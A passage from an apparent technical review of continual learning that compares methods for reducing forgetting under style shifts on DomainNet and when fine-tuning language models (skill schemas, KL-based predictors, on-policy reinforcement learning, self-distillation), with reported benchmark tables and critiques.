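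The method had higher accuracy and less forgetting than about 20 others on five benchmarks, and it relied less on misleading features. It also beat the other methods when human annotations replaced the language model and SAM 3, so the gain doesn't depend on those two systems. However, someone, or some other model, still has to know which features define a class. In the disjoint version of ConCon, the true rule can be identified only with such outside knowledge, because the shortcut fits every image as well as the true rule does.

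## Photographs, sketches and paintings: the DomainNet experiments

The shortcut in ConCon was an object in the picture, but in ordinary image collections the style of the whole picture can also be a shortcut. Researchers often study changes of style with DomainNet, a dataset that Peng and colleagues released in 2019. It has about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and QuickDraw (quick doodles).

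There are two common ways to turn it into a sequence of tasks. The table shows how each might begin.

| Stage | Same classes, new style | New classes, each group in its own style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 345 classes as clip art | 69 classes as photographs |
| 2 | All 345 classes as infographics | 69 other classes as infographics |
| 3 | All 345 classes as paintings | 69 other classes as paintings |

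If the classes stay the same throughout, the problem is domain-incremental, and by the end the model has seen bicycles in every style. If each stage introduces new classes instead, the model sees bicycles in only one style, and the test set must include bicycles in the other styles to measure how well the model recognizes them.

### Separate parameters for each style

Parameter isolation suits the first sequence well. Older versions reserve part of one network for each task. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that they have almost eliminated forgetting when the user states which task an input belongs to. Someone who maintains a known type of machine, for instance, can load that machine's model. But a DomainNet picture arrives without a style label, so the system has to work out the style.

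Wang, Huang and Hong (2022), in *S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this. They start from a large vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. A prompt here is not a written instruction. It is a short list of extra tokens, added to the image's own, whose values the training adjusts. The method works as follows:

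1. Freeze the pretrained transformer for good.
2. For each new domain, train a prompt of ten tokens and a classifier on that domain's images alone. Then freeze them too.
3. Run the domain's training images through the transformer without any prompt. Group the resulting features into five clusters and store the centre of each.
4. At test time, run the image through the transformer without a prompt and find the nearest stored centre. Then run it again with the prompt and classifier of the domain that the centre belongs to.

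Later training can't overwrite an earlier domain's prompt, so accuracy on that domain can fall only when some of its images are matched to a newer domain's centres.

A second version uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. This version also trains a text prompt for each domain. It adds about 81,000 parameters per domain, or 0.03% of the model.

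Wang and colleagues reported these accuracies on DomainNet, in per cent:

| Method | Stored images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L2P (one pool of prompts shared by all domains) | 0 | 40.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0 | 47.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0 | 49.2 |
| S-Prompts, images only | 0 | 50.6 |
| DyTox (prompts with replay) | 17,250 | 62.9 |
| S-Prompts with CLIP | 0 | 67.8 |
| Joint training of the CLIP version | all | 64.1 |

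The CLIP version beat its own joint training. Wang and colleagues think this is because separate sets of prompts can handle such different styles better than a single set. But the table does not isolate the effect of separate prompts, because most of the competitors used a vision transformer without CLIP's text network. The image-only version is the fairer comparison, and it was barely ahead of Learning without Forgetting and far behind its own joint training, which reached 63.2%.

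### What a wrong choice of domain costs

Suppose the system picks the right domain for 80% of images and classifies 95% of those correctly. On the other 20% it uses the wrong domain's parameters and gets 60% right. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88.$$

In general, with a share $q$ of right choices, accuracy $a$ after a right choice and accuracy $b$ after a wrong one, the overall accuracy is $qa + (1-q)b$. Compared with always choosing correctly, the system loses

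$$a - \big[qa + (1-q)b\big] = (1-q)(a-b),$$

which here is 0.20 × 0.35, or 7 points. One image in five goes to the wrong parameters, but the loss is much smaller because every domain has the same classes, and a classifier for paintings of dogs may well recognise a sketched dog.

On CDDB-Hard, the set of fake images from five sources, Wang and colleagues found that the CLIP version chose the right source about 80% of the time. Accuracy averaged over the sources was 88.7%, compared with 92.7% when they supplied the right source. By the formula, a 4-point loss with 20% wrong choices means that accuracy was about 20 points lower on the images assigned to the wrong source. On DomainNet, they replaced the choice with a random one, which is wrong five times out of six, and accuracy dropped from 67.8% to 49.9%.

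Wrong choices cost more when the stages have different classes. Kim and colleagues study that case, class-incremental learning, by splitting each prediction into two parts. For an input $x$, a task $k$ and a class $j$ within that task,

$$P(k, j \mid x) = P(j \mid x, k)\; P(k \mid x).$$

The first factor is within-task prediction, such as telling a 1 from a 2 when the model knows the digit is one of the two. The second is task identification, deciding which pair the digit comes from. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the classification loss on an input is the within-task loss plus the identification loss. Neither loss can be negative, so the total is small only if both are small, and it is always small when they are. Kim and colleagues conclude that good within-task prediction and good task identification are necessary and sufficient for good classification, whether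 or not a method has separate components for them.

They also prove that identifying an input's task is roughly as hard as out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an input does not belong to a given task. A model with a reliable detector for each task could work out which task an input came from.

When each task has different classes, choosing the wrong task always gives a wrong answer, so $b = 0$. Accuracy in the example above is then 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% instead of 88%. Wang and colleagues report that their method gives unimpressive results in class-incremental learning, which they attribute to this sensitivity to wrong choices.

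### What has overtaken S-Prompts

SOYO (2025) replaced the nearest-centre rule with a small trained network that predicts the domain. According to *Time to Fake It* (2026), this network combines features from shallow and deep layers of the transformer. SOYO also gives each domain adapters, small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. Adapters change the features themselves, whereas prompts only add tokens for the frozen layers to attend to.

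In *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning*, Oh, Kong and Shin (2026) introduced a method called Lamarck and re-ran these and other methods with the same pretrained transformer, data splits and number of training passes. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over domains and five runs.

| Method | Parameters for each domain | DomainNet | Office-Home | CDDB-Hard |
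|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt | None, one shared pool of prompts | 50.6 | 86.6 | 72.9 |
| S-Prompts, images only | Prompt and classifier | 65.8 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| SOYO | Prompt, adapters and classifier | 69.9 | 85.1 | 79.2 |
| Lamarck | Prompts, adapters and classifier | 69.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 |

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the image-only version of S-Prompts scored 15 points higher on DomainNet than in its original publication. They used a different optimiser and more passes through the data, and they weighted every style equally, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

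The DomainNet results show the benefit of isolation. CODA-Prompt averaged 71.3% on each style right after learning it, about the same as SOYO's 71.0%. By the end of the sequence, CODA-Prompt's average had fallen to 50.6%, while SOYO's had fallen only to 69.9%.

Oh and colleagues also tested every domain's parameters on the images of every other domain, to separate errors in choosing the domain from errors in classification. They chose the domain with an untrained rule, which picks the one whose average feature is nearest after adjusting for how much each feature normally varies. On DomainNet, 11.9% of images were assigned the wrong parameters, but this lowered the accuracy of S-Prompts, SOYO and Lamarck by at most 2.6 points. On Office-Home, 16.2% were misassigned, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. SOYO was also more accurate with the untrained rule than with its own trained network,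 by 7 points on CDDB-Hard.

The formula overestimates the loss on DomainNet. Parameters from the wrong style were 30 to 40 points less accurate there on average, so the formula predicts a loss of about 4 points (11.9% of 35). The actual loss was probably smaller because the rule's mistakes are not random. A painting that the rule mistakes for a sketch probably looks like a sketch, so the parameters for sketches do better on it than they would on a typical painting.

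Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the classifiers, and better classifiers helped most on the styles furthest from ordinary photographs. Adding adapters to Lamarck's prompts raised its accuracy on QuickDraw doodles from 64.1% to 69.8% but left its accuracy on photographs at 87.2%.

Lamarck also raises $b$, the accuracy after a wrong choice, by starting each domain's parameters as a copy of the previous domain's. On CDDB-Hard, parameters from later domains then classified 82.1% of earlier domains' images correctly, compared with 59.4% when each domain started afresh. Copying added at most 0.6 points over the three datasets when the choice of domain was good, but between 1.7 and 4.4 points when the researchers fitted the rule on only two images per domain.

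### A style the model has never seen

If the system has no stored parameters for the new image's style, it cannot choose the right ones, and its accuracy is the value of $b$ for the nearest domain. Preserving the old domains perfectly does not raise this accuracy.

On DomainNet, $b$ can be low. In tests by Oh and colleagues, S-Prompts parameters for a later style classified only 31.5% of images from earlier styles correctly, about 35 percentage points less than those styles' own parameters did. Parameters for the nearest style should do better than this average, which includes pairs as different as photographs and doodles.

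Wang and colleagues tested performance on unseen domains directly, using two other datasets. On CORe50, they trained on eight of the 11 settings and tested on the other three. The CLIP version scored 89.1%, compared with 93.2% for joint training on the same eight settings. The image-only version scored 83.1%, compared with 84.0% for joint training. A pretrained network can evidently handle a new background or new lighting.

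Results were less even for fake images. After training on all five CDDB-Hard sources, the CLIP version scored 92.5%, 75.7% and 64.4% on three unseen sources, where guessing would score 50%. Training on more sources helped with two of them, but accuracy on the third was already 63.5% after the first source.

An alternative to choosing one domain's parameters is to take a vote among the predictions from all of them. On DomainNet, where all the styles were known, voting scored 58.9%, better than choosing a domain at random but 9 points worse than choosing the nearest one.

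### New classes in a new style: less forgetting

Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*, found that changing the style along with the classes at each stage reduces forgetting, even though changing both looks harder. They compared a sequence in which every group of classes appeared as photographs with one in which each group had a different style. The table gives their results on DomainNet, with forgetting in percentage points and accuracy in per cent, averaged over all training stages.

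| Method | Forgetting, one style | Forgetting, new style per task | Accuracy, one style | Accuracy, new style per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL (replay) | 41.3 | 22.9 | 57.4 | 63.3 |
| BiC (replay) | 36.2 | 13.1 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 46.6 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 45.0 |
| MEMO (replay and added layers) | 10.7 | 8.3 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| DER (a new feature extractor per task) | 34.2 | 9.6 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
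| L2P (shared prompts) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 91.4 | 83.5 |

DER here is unrelated to the replay method DER++. Forgetting fell for every method except L2P, often by more than half. Chen and Zhou got similar results with pretrained networks and with a different order of styles. But average accuracy fell for four of the six methods. They attribute this to styles such as doodles being harder to learn in the first place. A task that starts with a low score also has less accuracy to lose.

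That can't be the whole explanation, because the first task consisted of the same photographs in both sequences, and the networks forgot it less when later tasks changed style. Chen and Zhou examined this with a version of CIFAR-100 in which a style-transfer network had changed the style of the images in the later tasks. They measured two quantities that closely match the two factors of Kim and colleagues. For Learning without Forgetting, the share of test images that the network assigned to the right task rose from 49% to 85%. Its accuracy on the first task, when choosing only among that task's classes, rose from 42% to 84%.

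The second figure suggests that the network kept more of what it had learned. Chen and Zhou also measured how much the most heavily changed parameters overlapped between consecutive tasks. On DomainNet the overlap fell from 74% to 57% for iCaRL, so training on a new style apparently interferes less with the parameters that earlier tasks use.

The first figure depends on the researchers having tested each task in the style in which the network had learned it. For example, a network that had learned chairs only as doodles was tested on more doodles of chairs. Any doodle in the test set therefore belonged to that task, so the style alone identified the group of classes. Style was a confounder, like the blue objects in ConCon, and it remained valid in the test.

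L2P got worse in both respects on the repainted images. Its transformer is frozen, and Chen and Zhou suggest that its few trainable prompts overfit an unfamiliar style and lose what they had learned before.

Chen and Zhou then tried to get the benefit without changing any pictures. Their method, DisCo, adds a penalty that pushes a new task's features away from the average features of earlier tasks. On ordinary CIFAR-100, DisCo cut iCaRL's forgetting from 51.3 to 34.0 points and raised its average accuracy from 64.2% to 70.1%.

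### The same classes tested in other styles

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning*, used a similar training sequence but a different test. Each task introduced new classes in one randomly chosen style, and the researchers then tested the model on those classes in every style that appeared anywhere in the sequence. They point out that preserving each task's mapping perfectly would not be enough, because the mapping covers only the style in which the model learned the task.

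They split DomainNet into ten tasks. They also used CORe50 and DigitsDG, which has the ten digits in four styles, including handwriting and house numbers. All the methods started from a pretrained vision transformer. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for classes tested in the style they were learned in ("own") and in the styles of other tasks ("other").

| Method | DomainNet, own | DomainNet, other | CORe50, own | CORe50, other | Digits, own | Digits, other |
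|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Prompts | 47.3 | 6.0 | 69.9 | 24.5 | 45.7 | 0.4 |
| L2P | 50.0 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| RanPAC | 67.8 | 30.6 | 100.0 | 52.3 | 89.3 | 1.4 |
| SLCA | 66.8 | 33.9 | 98.9 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 41.4 |
| SLCA with DoT | 66.8 | 34.5 | 99.2 | 83.1 | 87.9 | 52.9 |

RanPAC, which stores statistics of each class's features, recognised 89% of digits in their training style and 1.4% in other styles. Guessing among ten digits would score 10%, so the model must have been systematically choosing a wrong digit, most probably one it had learned in the style of the test image. S-Prompts probably fails for the same reason. It routes an image by its style, so if the only house numbers in training were 7s and 8s, it processes a house-number 3 with parameters that were never trained on a 3. The same routing helped S-Prompts in the domain-incremental sequence.

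Yan and colleagues propose DoT, a method that is meant to break this link between style and class. It relies on the observation that the middle layers of a pretrained transformer separate images by style, while the last layer separates them by class. After each task, the system stores the average and spread of the last-layer features for every class, and 16 samples of features from all layers for every style. It then trains a small module to combine the two. Given the features of a "3" and a sample of house-number style, the module estimates the features of a house-number 3. One loss pulls this estimate towards other features of the same class, and another towards those of the same style. The system retrains its output layer on these estimates for every pair of class and style, then discards the module.

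The effect of adding DoT on images outside the training style varies widely. Adding it to SLCA gained 11.5 points on the digits, 2.7 on CORe50 and 0.6 on DomainNet, where the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Adding it to L2P gained 18 points on CORe50 and 4 on DomainNet, but lost 8 on the digits.

Forgetting explains only part of the accuracy gap between a task's own style and other styles. For CORe50, Yan and colleagues also tested all the tasks in an eleventh setting that no task had used. SLCA finished at 80.5% there after forgetting 7.5 points, so its best score was about 88%. Its final score in the training settings was 99%, so most of the gap between 80.5% and 99% existed before any forgetting. In the Pi0 experiments, by contrast, later training accounted for more of the loss in altered scenes than the initial drop did.

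### Whether the test sets explain the disagreement

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and Zhou measured forgetting on images in the training style (the "own" columns), while Yan and colleagues found the failures in the "other" columns. A network that uses style to identify the task looks stable when style and class always go together, but relying on style produces wrong answers when the test breaks this pairing.

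This probably explains most of the disagreement, but no one has tested it directly. Yan and colleagues did not compare forgetting with and without a change of style, and Chen and Zhou did not test their networks on crossed pairs, such as doodles of a class learned from photographs. Testing their networks this way would show whether the reduced interference between parameters also helps in other styles.

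Earlier work suggests one way to avoid the problem. Simon, Faraki and colleagues (2022), in *On Generalizing Beyond Domains in Cross-Domain Continual Learning*, used 126 DomainNet classes, with images in four styles: photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. They trained a model on each new group of classes in three styles at once, stored a few old images for replay, and tested all the classes in the fourth style. Every task contained the same three styles, so the model could not use style to tell the tasks apart.

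They report that standard methods still forgot a lot on DomainNet. Even the best lost about 13 points, against 10 for their own method, which learns a separate measure of similarity for each class and distils from a running average of past models. But accuracy was only slightly lower on a style not seen in training. For Learning without Forgetting with ten tasks, their figures average 61.1% on a style when it was in the training data and 56.7% when it was not, a gap of 4.4 points. Their own method scored higher on both, at 64.3% and 59.6%, with almost the same gap.

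The corresponding gap for SLCA in the experiment by Yan and colleagues was 33 points. Some of the difference arises because Simon and colleagues left out doodles and infographics, used a replay memory and had fewer classes. But the most obvious difference between the two experiments is whether the model sees each class in several styles during that class's training stage.

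## Language models trained on one subject after another

School subjects are domains too. Geometry problems look different from algebra problems, but learning geometry doesn't change the correct answers to either. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on algebra, counting and probability, geometry, and intermediate algebra, in that order. The models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, have about three billion parameters each and could already follow instructions. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions.

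Liu and colleagues argue that replay, distillation and weight regularisation all keep a model close to its old state, which does little to help it learn a new subject. They propose expressing the new material through procedures the model already uses.

### Change in outputs and change in representations

Training can change a language model's outputs, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and it can change the representations behind them. Liu and colleagues call the first "surface drift" and the second "representation drift". They measure each as an average over a set of inputs $x$:

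$$G_{\text{output}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad G_{\text{repr}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{Dist}\big(h_\theta(x),\, h_{\theta_0}(x)\big).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before training and $\theta$ is the model after, $p$ is the distribution over next words, and $h$ is the activations in one fixed layer. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

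A model's representation can change while its answer stays the same, because different activations can produce the same output. For example, if a model computes its answer by adding two activations, (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 4. If only the last layer changes, the answer changes but the representation does not.

Liu and colleagues found that outputs and hidden states changed by different amounts in the models they examined. They conclude that constraining outputs, as replay and distillation do, doesn't necessarily control representations, and that constraining parameters doesn't necessarily preserve answers. Si and Qin's work on image networks is consistent with the first conclusion, since representations drifted under replay while accuracy held up. But Liu and colleagues measure the two kinds of drift only to motivate their method. They evaluate the method by accuracy, so their experiments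 don't show whether it reduces either kind.

### Adding a general procedure to each prompt

Their method is called Skill Schema Transport. A skill schema is a short description of how to solve a type of problem, with its goal, its steps, when it applies and the usual mistakes, but without the vocabulary of a particular subject. For each subject, the method works as follows:

1. The current model reads the worked solution to each training problem and writes a schema for it.
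2. The system looks for similar schemas in a memory, which starts with a fixed set of general skills. It can revise, merge or delete entries, and it adds a new one only when at least two problems need it.
3. The system adds the two best-matching schemas to the problem's prompt and trains the model to write the worked solution. The schema is only context, so the model doesn't learn to write it out.
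4. At test time, the model receives the problem alone.

For example, one training problem is to solve $u/2 + 3 = 7$. The added schema, "Algebraic Substitution and Equation Solving", is to rewrite the relation, isolate the variable, solve and check. The target is the ordinary solution, which subtracts 3, multiplies by 2 to get $u = 8$ and checks the result.

Liu and colleagues support the method with an argument about a simplified model. Suppose some parameters affect the output only when the prompt contains a schema, while the shared parameters always affect it. Plain training has to find a change $\delta$ in the shared parameters that satisfies $A\delta = r$, where $r$ is the required change in outputs and $A$ describes how the outputs respond to the shared parameters. With a schema in the prompt, the condition becomes

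$$A\delta + S\eta = r,$$

where $\eta$ is the change in the schema-only parameters and $S$ is their effect. Choosing $\eta = 0$ gives back the original condition, so the smallest $\delta$ that works cannot be larger than before. Smaller changes in the shared parameters put a tighter limit on the damage to old abilities.

Under the same assumption, the model can't use anything stored in the schema-only parameters during the tests, because the tests leave out the schema. The argument therefore explains why the method might reduce forgetting, but not why it would help the model learn the new subject better.

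### Results on the four subjects

The table shows accuracy in per cent at the end of the sequence. Forgetting is measured in the standard way, as the best score minus the final score, averaged over the first three subjects. GSM8K is a separate benchmark of grade-school word problems. The intermediate algebra scores are approximate because they are calculated from the averages.

| Model | Training | Algebra | Counting | Geometry | Intermediate algebra | Average | Forgetting (points) | GSM8K |
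|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 45.0 | 28.5 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 26.3 | – | 63.0 |
| Qwen | Plain sequential | 26.6 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 42.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen | With schemas | 40.3 | 24.7 | 20.5 | 15.1 | 25.1 | 7.1 | 39.2 |
| Llama | None | 8.2 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 8.7 | – | 67.5 |
| Llama | Plain sequential | 30.0 | 20.2 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 20.3 | 4.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama | With schemas | 31.8 | 21.7 | 20.9 | 17.0 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 61.8 |

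The Qwen model lost nearly all of its ability to solve grade-school problems after plain training on competition mathematics, but kept more than half of it when trained with schemas. Averaged over five general benchmarks, including GSM8K, the original model scored 74.8%, the plainly trained one 58.9% and the one trained with schemas 72.1%.

Even with the method, the Qwen model ended up slightly worse overall on the four subjects than before this training, improving only on the last one, intermediate algebra. Llama improved on all four, but its initial scores were suspiciously low. A model that solves 67% of word problems should solve more than 8% of algebra problems, so the training may partly have taught it to format answers the way the MATH test accepts. The method also barely reduced Llama's forgetting.

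The fall in Qwen's forgetting from 42.4 to 7.1 points deserves caution. If plain training ended at an average of 22% on the first three subjects after losing 42 points, its best scores must have averaged about 64%. The best scores with schemas averaged only 36%, so by this calculation the model trained with schemas forgot less mainly because it had learned less. But in another experiment, where each model trained on a single subject, plain training usually gained no more than training with schemas did. The two results are hard to reconcile. The final accuracies are better evidence, though Liu and colleagues don't report repeated runs with confidence intervals for every comparison.

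They ruled out the simple explanation that plain training had run too long. When they stopped it early, the Qwen model kept more of the earlier subjects but failed to learn the last one and did worse on related mathematics. Training with schemas also gave broadly similar results across four different subject orders.

A second sequence used reinforcement learning to train the same models to act in a simulated household and a web shop and to use a search tool. Forgetting was small even with plain sequential training, which lost 1.5 points for both models. With schemas, Qwen lost 0.8 points and Llama lost 1.3. General benchmark scores hardly changed. Schemas still raised Qwen's average on the three tasks from 73.0% to 78.8%, and Llama's from 74.5% to 77.8%.

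This suggests that reinforcement learning protects old abilities, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The reinforcement learning runs also used a tenth of the learning rate, one pass through the data instead of five, and different tasks.

### Whether keeping the old outputs would have been enough

Liu and colleagues compared their method with replay, using 500 stored problems from each earlier subject, and with an L2 penalty, which pulls every parameter back towards its original value. The method matched or beat both on the four subjects. Its advantage was largest on number theory, prealgebra and precalculus, which were not in the training sequence. Liu and colleagues argue that the advantage is larger there because the model has to transfer its procedures to new problems, and preserving old outputs is not enough for that.

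The experiment does not establish this, because neither baseline preserves the old model's outputs. The replay baseline trains on correct solutions to old problems, regardless of what the old model would have answered, and the L2 penalty constrains parameters, not outputs. The comparison omits distillation, which is the obvious test.

Marek and colleagues ran something closer to that test. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To get replay data, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a document and let it write the rest. It produced the kinds of text found in its pretraining data, such as a medical abstract, a retelling of Cinderella and a piece of Python code. During the Verilog training, they penalised any change in the model's next-word probabilities on this text.

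The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, and it worked equally well with text from another model's public training data. Replaying that text with the ordinary training loss caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning, perhaps because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text as well as Verilog. The benchmark questions were not in the replay data, so preserving outputs on broad text protected abilities beyond the texts replayed. Marek and colleagues did not test transfer to related new subjects, so the narrower claim by Liu and colleagues could still be right.

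### Forgetting and distance from the original model

If preserving outputs works, the size of the change in outputs should predict forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that it does, even when they measured the change only on the new task. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

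averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task. It is 0 if the two models give every answer $y$ the same probability, and large if the trained model has made answers that the original considered likely very improbable.

The researchers studied this with a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned from 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. For each digit, any answer that matched it in being even or odd was correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 4. It then trained on digits alone, and the researchers measured how much it forgot about clothing.

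Supervised training needs one specific answer for each picture. In one version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the correct parity, so it did not push the network toward a particular one.

Suppose the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20%. If supervised training moves it to 96% for the digit 0 and 1% for each of the others, the divergence is

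$$0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{0.96} + 4 \times 0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{0.01} \approx 2.1.$$

The network was always right about even and odd, before and after, so the whole change was unnecessary.

For each possible predictor, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve to forgetting across all their training runs and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

| Change between the original and the trained network | $R^2$ |
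|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to trained | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from trained to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Size of the change in activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised training fell on the same curve relating forgetting to change in the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning forgot less because it changed the outputs less. To check this, the researchers worked out the labels that would solve the new task with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, and trained on those. This supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

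This experiment is relevant to the distinction that Liu and colleagues draw, because change in outputs predicted forgetting much better than change in representations. But the experiment measured change in representations as plain distance between activations, which also counts harmless changes such as a rotation of the whole representation.

The pattern in language models was similar but looser. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct many times on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones, while supervised training produced similar gains only when the model also lost old abilities. The KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

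Reinforcement learning also preserved the representations better than supervised training did. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this on random Wikipedia paragraphs with a version of centred kernel alignment based only on near neighbours. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training that reached similar accuracy.

The KL finding is a correlation, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism behind it. Every run in the digit experiment used the same old and new data, so a developer can use the curve to predict which of several training runs will forget most, but not which new subject would cause the most forgetting. A small KL divergence on the new inputs also does not guarantee little forgetting. In the two-weight example of distillation, the outputs on the new inputs stayed the same while the answer to the old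 input fell by half.

### Training on the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that models trained with reinforcement learning forget less, and investigated why. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The supervised training used correct answers written by a larger Llama model.

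The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tests, two of which measure safety. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to the same question. REINFORCE is an older, simpler method.

| Model | Training | Instructions: gain / drop | Knowledge: gain / drop | Arithmetic: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
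| Llama 8B | Supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE forgot about as little as models trained with GRPO, so GRPO's way of scoring answers can't be what protects old abilities. Removing GRPO's penalty on KL divergence from the starting model also made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Both methods use on-policy data, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just generated.

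To limit forgetting, the training answers have to come from the current model. When Chen and colleagues generated answers once, from the starting model, and trained on the correct ones, the models forgot severely. When the models generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing and learned the task at least as well as with plain supervised training.

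To explain this, Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training used data drawn from the new task's target, while reinforcement learning used data drawn from the model's own curve. By the time the supervised version matched 90% of the target, it had lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old hump, because covering the new data took probability away from old knowledge. Reinforcement learning moved the second hump and left the first almost intact. But reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did.

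*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, for a similar mixture, supervised training ends up giving the old behaviour a weight of exactly $\lambda$, its share of the training data, so the weight is zero when there is no old data. KL-regularised reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour because that behaviour is already part of its target. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such a comparison depends on the targets as well as the training objectives, so it doesn't show that one objective is inherently safer.

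Chen and colleagues only partly confirmed the KL finding. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, but between the two kinds of supervised training, a larger divergence didn't reliably come with a larger drop. When a small Qwen model was trained on general knowledge, using its own earlier answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while using the larger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9.

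### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but developers often have only examples of good ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. The same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and a demonstration answer, with an instruction to respond in its own words, while the student sees only the question.

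The student writes an answer $y$, and at each word training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. In its theoretical form, the loss for a question $x$ and a demonstration $c$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big),$$

though the reverse direction of the divergence worked better in practice. The student thus trains on its own answers, and the teacher supplies what the demonstration adds.

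This works because showing a model an example changes its behaviour less than training it on examples does. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without help and all of them with a demonstration in the prompt. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 with the demonstration, compared with 1.26 after supervised training.

Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With SDFT, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, but with supervised training it lost earlier skills as soon as it moved on. SDFT also made the model better at using new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, compared with 80% after supervised training.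 These facts did not replace old ones.

SDFT needs a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. Training takes about four times as long as supervised training. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...". The method works poorly when the model has to change how it writes altogether, for example to start reasoning step by step.

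Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, adapted the idea to raw documents. The teacher is given the start of a document, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions for a later sentence without it. The model doesn't have to generate any text. Ordinary training on new documents lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by nearly 15 points on instruction following and more than 25 on mathematics. Their method lowered each score by fewer than 5 points.

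### Where reinforcement learning does forget

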